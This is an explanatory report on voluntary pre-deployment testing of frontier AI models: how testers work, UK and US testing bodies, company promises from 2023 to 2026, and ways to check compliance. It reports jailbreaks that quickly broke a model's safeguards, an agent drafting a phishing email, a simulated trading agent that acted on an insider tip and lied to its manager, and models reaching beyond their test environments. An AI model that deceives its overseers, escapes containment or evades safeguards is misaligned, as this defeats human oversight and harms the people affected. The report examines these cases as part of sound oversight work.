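# Voluntary testing of AI models before release: do companies keep their promises, and does anyone measure it?

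## Who tests AI models before release, and how

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. Developers run such tests themselves. In external testing, government scientists or private evaluators also examine the model for abilities that could cause serious harm and for ways around the safeguards against it. The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

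"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, who created the UK's testing institute when he was prime minister, in an interview in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Since 2023 the leading companies have promised governments that outsiders may test their most capable models, but no general law in the UK or the US requires them to allow it. When a company says that outsiders will test its next model, it is hard to know whether they did and whether the test mattered, in large part because of the way tests are run.

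### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the institute prepares to test a model. Staff write the tests, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance, so that they can begin as soon as they get access. They also give each company and each testing exercise separate code names. The post predates February 2025, so some details may have changed.

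The company then gives testers access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels by depth. With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them the whole model, including all its internals. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. The public usually sees nothing of this stage, but in an October 2026 speech covered by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as a model then under evaluation.

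The next tests are capability tests, which measure what the model can do. Testers concentrate on abilities that could cause large-scale harm: breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and acting autonomously outside human oversight (usually called loss of control). The cheapest method is a set of questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right; the best got about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

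Question sets provide little evidence of what happens when a person or software uses the answers, so UK AISI also runs agent tests, in which the model gets tools and must complete a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. It also brings in specialists to probe the model by hand. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI warned against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone.

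A model capable of something dangerous may still refuse to do it. Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, stop a model from giving dangerous help, and safeguard tests measure how hard they are to get past. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques meant to make the model ignore its restrictions. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes early work with the firm Faculty AI in which users broke one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated jailbreaks took only a couple of hours. The results of such a test apply to the set-up the testers used. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model plus the interface, filters and data connections around it, and points out that many systems with different risks can use the same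 model.

The testers then report privately to the company, ideally early enough for it to fix what they found. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate, and aims to publish only some of its results. The company may summarise the findings in its system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests, risks and limits. Companies also give information to testers, sometimes only as a brief summary. For example, OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues.

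Finally, the company alone decides whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards first. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told British MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

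Outsiders can usually see a model's release and its system card, and occasionally some of the testers' findings. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, UK AISI published its findings six days later, The Star reported. The public rarely learns what the testers' report to the company said or how much it influenced the release decision. If a company has a model tested externally and never releases it, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about.

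### What testers ask of the company

Testers want a copy of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. If they can test only the release version and it doesn't explain how to culture a pathogen, they cannot tell whether it lacks the information or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because a jailbreak found after release could expose whatever the safeguards were blocking. AISI asked for a "helpful only" model alongside the one meant for release, plus the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. With both versions, testers can measure how dangerous the model is without safeguards and how well the safeguards work in the release version.

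Companies have reason to hesitate, because a dishonest evaluator could use such a copy for a real cyberattack, and a leak of what testers learned about the filters would help others evade them. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, legal agreements and practices from other industries can probably contain these risks. Some companies evidently agree. In May 2026, the US centre said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The number of tests still run on models with all safeguards on is unknown.

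The second request is for time. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. AISI set out three tiers of testing. The lightest, which was fully automated, took one to two weeks including checking and reporting. The standard tier needed another one to two weeks of testing, and the most intensive needed several weeks. A week is therefore barely enough for the lightest tier, although testers may well have become faster since.

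Outside testers also want a model close to the one the public will get, which conflicts with their request for time to test. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the earlier testing starts, the more the tested version may differ from the final one. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions similar enough to the final product, but it described how similar they need to be as an open scientific question. A statement that outsiders tested a model is therefore more useful if it specifies which version they tested.

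### The testers and their legal powers

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in July 2026 moved it from the science ministry, which the government was dissolving, to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked with the institute to test models, according to its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

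UK AISI has no legal power over a release. In 2024 it described itself as "not a regulator" but a secondary check, and that has not changed. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release, or action when its assessment differs from the company's.

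Testers can lose access quickly, as UK AISI did in autumn 2026. In April it had been the only government body outside the US to get Mythos for testing. In September it confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the US had access to the successor, Mythos 5.1. The Tribune, citing Politico's sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US testing was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as a block on testers outside the US. By 12 October testing had resumed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits work with the developers and the US government, which suggests that the institute needed the consent of both.

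The American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from safety research towards standards and national security. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). From here on, this report uses CAISI for all three periods.

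CAISI negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or information, and it cannot delay or block a release. Companies can also withdraw from their agreements at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

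Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has had a role in testing AI models alongside CAISI's. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That limit is about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum in Europe.

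The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and the same official helps set the threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch an error. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Control over CAISI may also be shifting. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House.

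Private evaluators test models by arrangement with the companies. The two mentioned most often, METR (formerly ARC Evals) and Apollo Research, are known for studying what AI agents do when acting on their own. Neither has legal power over releases or guaranteed access to models. In one METR experiment, researchers told an agent to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Apollo built a simulated trading firm in which an agent, under pressure and aware that insider trading was illegal, acted on an illicit tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about it. AISI presented both experiments as demonstrations at the Bletchley summit, with a caution that Apollo's single example doesn't measure how likely such behaviour is in real use.

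### What "voluntary" means

Under these arrangements, a company may decline to take part, or submit one model and withhold the next. It also ultimately decides which version testers get and for how long, and it can release the model regardless of what they find. The testing agreements themselves impose no legal penalty for any of this.

Companies still face pressure when they choose whether to agree to testing. The Next Web interprets the US agreements partly as a way for companies to head off legislation, and notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Pressure can also work against testing, as the British found in September. When a promised test does not take place, it is hard to tell from outside whether the company went back on its word or a government pressured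 it.

The main promises and frameworks, in order of date:

- **July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, including external testing before release.
- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park, governments and leading companies agree to collaborate on testing the next generation of models.
- **May 2024:** Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
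- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with CAISI.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign.
- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign agreements with CAISI.
- **August 2026:** The White House finalises the voluntary framework that the June executive order called for.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers controls on frontier models and outside audits.

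## What the companies have promised

Whether a company has broken its promise depends on the promise's wording. The promises differ in which models they cover, who tests those models, what access the testers get, how long before release they get it, what happens after a bad result, what the company publishes, and who checks that the company complied. Apart from the EU's code of practice, which supplements a law, none of the promises sets a minimum time for testing or names an outsider to check compliance.

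### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they committed to "internal and external red-teaming", in which people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses. They promised to use independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The testing would focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.

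The text gives no one but the company a say in who the experts are. The red-teaming clause gives government testers no role, and governments appear only in a separate promise to share information about risks.

The red-teaming clause also lacks the words "before release", but the material around it includes that timing. The document's introduction describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes external testing. The White House's summary, which the think tank CNAS (2023) reproduced with comments, describes the companies testing their systems "before their release". It is therefore fair to read the clause as a promise of pre-deployment testing, but a company could keep that promise by testing for a single day.

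The scope clause is harder to interpret. The July commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, plus DALL-E 2 for images. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant July 2023, the threshold stayed at roughly the level of GPT-4, and the leading companies' main models have long since passed it. If it meant the date of each release, the promise covered only models more powerful than any other in the industry, and a company in second place could keep releasing untested models without breaking it. The text also gives no way to measure "overall more powerful", so it is unclear whether the promise would cover a model that was much better at hacking but slightly worse at everything else.

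In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their commitments differed in scope from July's, although Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described them as mirroring the earlier ones. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the new commitments applied to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The scope probably changed because few of the eight were about to overtake GPT-4, so the July clause would have required almost nothing of them. The September document names no companies, and it is unclear whether the new scope ever applied to the original seven.

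Suppose Company A's best released model scores 90 on some agreed scale of ability, and Company B's best scores 70. B then releases a model that scores 80. If the industry frontier moves with each release, B's new model is outside the July scope but inside the September one. Next, A releases a cheaper model that scores 85. Neither scope covers it, even though it is more capable than any of B's models. The September wording therefore brought in companies behind the frontier, but it still left out strong models from leading companies if those models were less capable than the company's own best.

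The September text also added two qualifications. Red-teaming had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", and companies had to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualification makes sense for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to help anyone grow a pathogen, but it also lets a company decide which dangers are relevant before any outsider has tested for them.

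Both versions contain stronger publication commitments than most later ones. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release within scope, including the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Neither version specifies what a company must do if the tests go badly. The reporting promise in both versions applies only to public releases, so it would not cover a model that its developer withholds from the public, such as Mythos.

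The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The US has no such general law, so the commitments probably still apply by their own terms, although the companies made them to a previous administration.

### The summits at Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what participants agreed on at the Bletchley summit. The participants were ten countries, the EU, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests should take place both before and after deployment. The statement sets no access terms or deadlines, and does not commit any company to hand a model to anyone. It is more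 modest than Sunak's description of the summit's outcome as a "historic agreement" on testing, in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

Most of the specific tasks in the statement fall to governments. They recognised their growing role in ensuring external evaluations of models developed in their own countries, and planned to share the results with other countries where they could do so safely. The UK was to build its new institute's testing process in time for models due in 2024. Developers were responsible for designing and running their own safety tests.

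Many people nonetheless believed that the companies had promised access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. It also cited a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given UK AISI that access. Whether those three broke a promise depends on what they told the British government outside the published statement. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had warned at the summit that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

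The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organisations made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are much more specific. The signatories included the main American developers, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, also has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

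Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the only promise under which a bad result is supposed to stop a release. However, the company also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It can later revise its approach if it explains the change publicly.

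The Seoul wording on external testing is looser. The companies listed external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats" among the current best practices they would implement. Their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, the companies' home governments, and other bodies those governments deem appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the US government. For these three companies, UK AISI qualifies only if the US government deems it appropriate or if it counts as an independent evaluator.

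The commitments apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They therefore cover a model that only equals the best, which the White House text of July 2023 did not. A company well behind the leaders may never have made a model that the commitments cover, and several of the 16 signatories were in that position when they signed.

The companies agreed to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would share more details with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by reporting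 that no outsiders take part.

### Agreements with the government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first published promises of access for a particular tester in August 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for CAISI to receive access to the company's "major new models" "prior to and following their public release". CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as not legally binding.

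NIST announced the agreements but did not publish them. The announcement does not define "major", describe the access, or specify how early CAISI would get it or what a company would do with the feedback. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier company.

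Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI filled some of that gap in May 2026 with agreements that, according to NIST, "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", as well as testing after release. An agreement can enable testing without obliging a company to submit any given model. The phrase "major new models" no longer appears, and nothing in the announcement shows which models the companies would submit.

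According to the May announcement, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. NIST presented supplying versions with reduced safeguards as common practice rather than a term of the agreements. In 2024, the stated purpose was research on safety risks and how to reduce them. By 2026, it included voluntary product improvements, national security, and government understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

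CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements. A spokesperson said those with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The 2024 wording may therefore no longer be in force, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are still committed to giving CAISI access to their major new models.

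Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with UK AISI at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the work under both agreements includes testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards. The American agreement covers better methods for probing models for unexpected behaviour and ways they could be misused, including shared datasets and workflows, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The British agreement covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts.

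IT Pro's article begins by saying that all three companies agreed to give both governments their models for pre-deployment testing, but the only British agreement it describes is Microsoft's, which resembles a research partnership more than a promise about each release.

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI, and neither summit text obliged them to refuse. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allowed the companies to give the institute early access but did not require them to.

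### The 2026 executive order and the August framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no promise by any company. The text in the Federal Register calls for a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer could also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who would get a covered model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

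The government's window of up to 30 days comes before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. This improves on the 2023 commitments because it covers models that only selected organisations ever receive. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one afternoon would comply with the order. The original proposal was 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the earlier version could hinder American competitiveness.

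The order bases the threshold for a covered model on "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was unusually helpful for making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered. The Congressional Research Service pointed to other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks.

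Under its own terms, the order does not impose mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline the review, and a bad result gives the government no new power to stop a release. But the government may have other powers. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

The White House kept the finished framework private, so the public account of its contents comes from people whom officials had briefed. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That appears broader than the order's focus on hacking, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art"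 or a national security risk. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The exclusion matters because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after a problem emerges, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore arguably more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

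Axios also reported that the models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. At a meeting in August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release, which leaves companies less time to fix problems before release. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

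### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft, which had signed testing agreements in May, was not among them. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

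1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
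3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses the company's controls, and no one outside the company has to test each model before release. A company that released five models in a year could satisfy the third layer by having an auditor examine its monitoring systems once, even if no outsider tested any of the models. Sending all five to CAISI would not satisfy the layer unless someone also assessed the company's controls.

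Controls are worth auditing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments. These containment failures happened during the companies' own tests, and an outsider who examined only a finished model could easily have missed them. But auditing controls is a poor substitute for testing whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

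The accord also leaves much of the audit arrangements to the companies. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no auditor qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods or duty to publish the results, and no rule for what the board committee must do about a serious problem. It also doesn't establish a common auditor appointed by the government, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it currently carries no legal penalties.

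### Which promises an outsider could check

The table sets out the published or reported terms. A dash means that they include nothing specific on the question.

| Promise or framework | Which models | Which testers | What access | How long before release | After a bad result | What is published | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Beyond the industry frontier | Independent experts | – | No minimum | – | Report on each significant release | – |
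| White House, September 2023 | Beyond the company's own best | Independent experts | – | No minimum | – | Report on each significant release | – |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The "next generation" | Developers and governments | – | No minimum | – | Governments plan to share results with each other | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Equal to or beyond the most advanced | Outside evaluators, "as appropriate" | – | No minimum | No release if risks stay above the company's threshold | Safety framework, with exceptions for details | The company, which explains any outside role |
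| OpenAI and Anthropic with CAISI, August 2024 | "Major new models" | CAISI | – | No minimum | Feedback to the company | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI with CAISI, May 2026 | – | CAISI and other US agencies | Often reduced safeguards, in practice | No minimum | Voluntary improvements | – | – |
| Microsoft with UK AISI, May 2026 | Microsoft's frontier models | UK AISI | – | No minimum | – | – | – |
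| Order 14409 and August framework, 2026 | Closed, state-of-the-art, with national security risks | Several US agencies | Secure storage and logs; near-final version preferred | Up to 30 days | – | – | – |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Frontier models, undefined | Auditor assesses controls | – | – | Company fixes problems; board committee oversees | – | Internal team, auditor and board check controls, not compliance with the accord |

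Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. Anyone could see whether a Seoul signatory had published a safety framework by the French summit, and whether the framework contained thresholds and described outsiders' involvement. When a 2023 signatory releases a model that is plainly the most powerful in the industry, anyone can check whether it has published a report and whether the report includes the results of adversarial testing. Models near the edge of the scope are harder to judge, because the companies never agreed on how to measure "overall more powerful".

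Outsiders can partly check the 2023 promise of external red-teaming. It applies to all major releases in scope, so a single clear omission would break it. A journalist can ask any testers the company names what they did, but if it names none, outsiders cannot tell whether it used none or just did not mention them. The promise is also easy to keep, since a brief engagement with a few experts would probably be enough.

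Only the signatories to the CAISI agreements can check whether they are kept. CAISI knows which models it received and when, and can compare that list with what the companies released, but the public has neither the list nor the agreements. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is also hard for outsiders to check. Unless testers publish their own findings, outsiders would mostly learn of a breach only if the company reported that its model had crossed a threshold and released it anyway. For the accord, an outsider could confirm that a company has an auditor and a board committee if the company names them, but this would not show whether the audits were any good.

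Neither the Bletchley statement nor the executive order contains a company promise that outsiders can check. Developers that join the August framework may accept more definite terms, but the public has not seen the text, so it cannot check whether they comply.

Over three years, the companies have moved from promising public reports and tests by unnamed experts towards promising tests by government testers who work in private. These testers may well learn more, especially from models with reduced safeguards, but outsiders can check less of what the companies do. The biggest gap, unchanged since 2023, is that a company could give testers a fully safeguarded version of its new model two days before launch without breaking the published wording of any of these promises.

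## How to tell whether a testing promise was kept

A company can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its new model whether the institute spent six weeks with a copy that had no safeguards or one day with the release version. The announcement would also be true whether the company fixed the problems the institute found or ignored its report.

Companies rarely define what would count as keeping their testing promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2023 commitments contain no clear criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. Anyone checking a promise therefore has to choose a measure first, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

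### Six measures

The table runs from the weakest measure to the strongest.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testers got access | Confirmation that a named tester received a named model | Company and tester; sometimes public |
| 2. Access came before release | Dates on which access began, testing ended and the first customers got the model | Company and tester; the launch date is usually public |
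| 3. Time and depth sufficed | The version tested, its safeguards, the tools and computing power available, and which tests the testers finished or abandoned | Company and tester |
| 4. The company acted on the findings | The findings, a record of what the company changed, and ideally a retest | Mostly the company |
| 5. The findings were published | The public report, plus the private one to judge what is missing | Anyone can read the public report; company and tester hold the private one |
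| 6. The company did something it would not have done without the promise | Evidence of what would have happened otherwise | Nobody directly; the company's internal plans come closest |

The measures are listed by how well they show whether the promise did any good. A company doesn't have to meet them in sequence, since it can fix a flaw without publishing anything about it, or publish a full report without changing anything.

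"Took part in testing" can describe very different roles, so the phrase doesn't confirm that a tester had access to a model. In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes ran a joint exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the main testing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no record of Kenya running any of the models. Kenya's contribution was substantial, but it is not evidence that Kenya had access. The best public evidence of access is a statement from the tester that names the model. A company's statement that names the tester is also useful, because the tester can contradict it.

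The dates of testing and release need careful checking because companies often release a model in stages, first to a few selected customers and later to everyone. A test between those two stages might still protect the public, but it comes too late to count as pre-deployment testing. The date testers reported their findings matters as well as the date they got access. For example, testers might get a model on Monday but not report their findings until Friday, two days after the company launched it.

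It is harder to tell whether a company acted on what testers found. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the ideal as a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide on release. Suppose testers find a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the company adds a filter. Unless the testers can try the model again, they don't know whether the filter stops the jailbreak or only the exact prompts in their report. If testers find nothing serious, it would be unfair to count a lack of changes against the company. A company may also have a good reason to reject a finding, so the most useful record would include its reasons as well as its fixes.

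Publication is the easiest of the stronger measures to check, but a sentence in a system card and a 40-page report by the testers would both count. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on a Canadian government site, recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and the contexts to which the results apply. Without those details, readers can easily take "the model did not help with biological weapons" to mean more than the test supports. A company can also summarize a tester's findings accurately and still leave out the most worrying one, and readers can't detect this unless the tester is free to publish its own account.

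### Coverage, and how to get to 100%

The measures above apply to one model at a time. To judge a company's record, an outsider needs to know how often it had its models tested. The natural figure is coverage:

**coverage = in-scope models externally tested before release ÷ all in-scope models released**

A model is in scope if the wording of the promise covers it. Suppose a company releases ten models in two years, and eight are in scope. It gives six of the eight to a government institute, four of them before launch. The institute publishes results for two of those four.

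| What an outsider counts | Models | Share of the eight in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the institute at any time | 6 | 75% |
| Tested before launch | 4 | 50% |
| Tested before launch, with published results | 2 | 25% |

The company's coverage is 50%, but its press office could truthfully cite the three-quarters of its in-scope models that the institute received, and a critic could cite the mere quarter for which the public saw results.

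Now suppose the company decides that only three of its models count, perhaps because the promise covers only models "more powerful than the industry frontier." If the institute tested all three before launch, coverage is 100%, even though the testing hasn't changed. This is a practical problem, because the White House changed the scope of its own commitments between July and September 2023. A coverage figure means little unless it comes with a list of the models in the denominator.

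Making that list requires deciding which releases count as separate models. A company might release a model in three sizes, or update it every month under the same name. If testers examined only the first version of the largest size, an outsider could count one model and one test, or a dozen models and one test. A sensible rule would be to count any release that has weaker safeguards than the version testers saw, or that the company describes as more capable, but no promise contains such a rule.

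Every model also counts equally toward coverage, so failing to test a small, cheap model lowers the percentage as much as failing to test the company's most capable one. The names of the untested models are therefore at least as informative as the percentage.

Outsiders usually can't calculate coverage. In the invented example, suppose the public knows about the two tests with published results and nothing about the other six in-scope models. Coverage could then be anywhere from 25%, if nobody tested the six before release, to 100%, if testers examined them all in private. The public couldn't tell that the true figure is 50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work. Most of the 2023 commitments did not oblige companies to publish evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without leaving any public trace. The institute could narrow the range considerably by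 publishing the names of the models it received and the dates, without any findings.

### What evaluators say adequate access requires

Coverage says nothing about the quality of each test. For that, an outsider needs a standard for adequate access, and there is now at least one written by evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, issued its minimum conditions for independent testing in 2025 under the name AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, evaluators need:

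- **Technical access.** At a minimum, evaluators can send the model open-ended queries. Ideally they can also examine its internals.
- **Computing power.** They have enough to explore, and to repeat and refine their tests.
- **Time.** They have long enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Analytic autonomy.** They decide what to test and how, and how to present the results.
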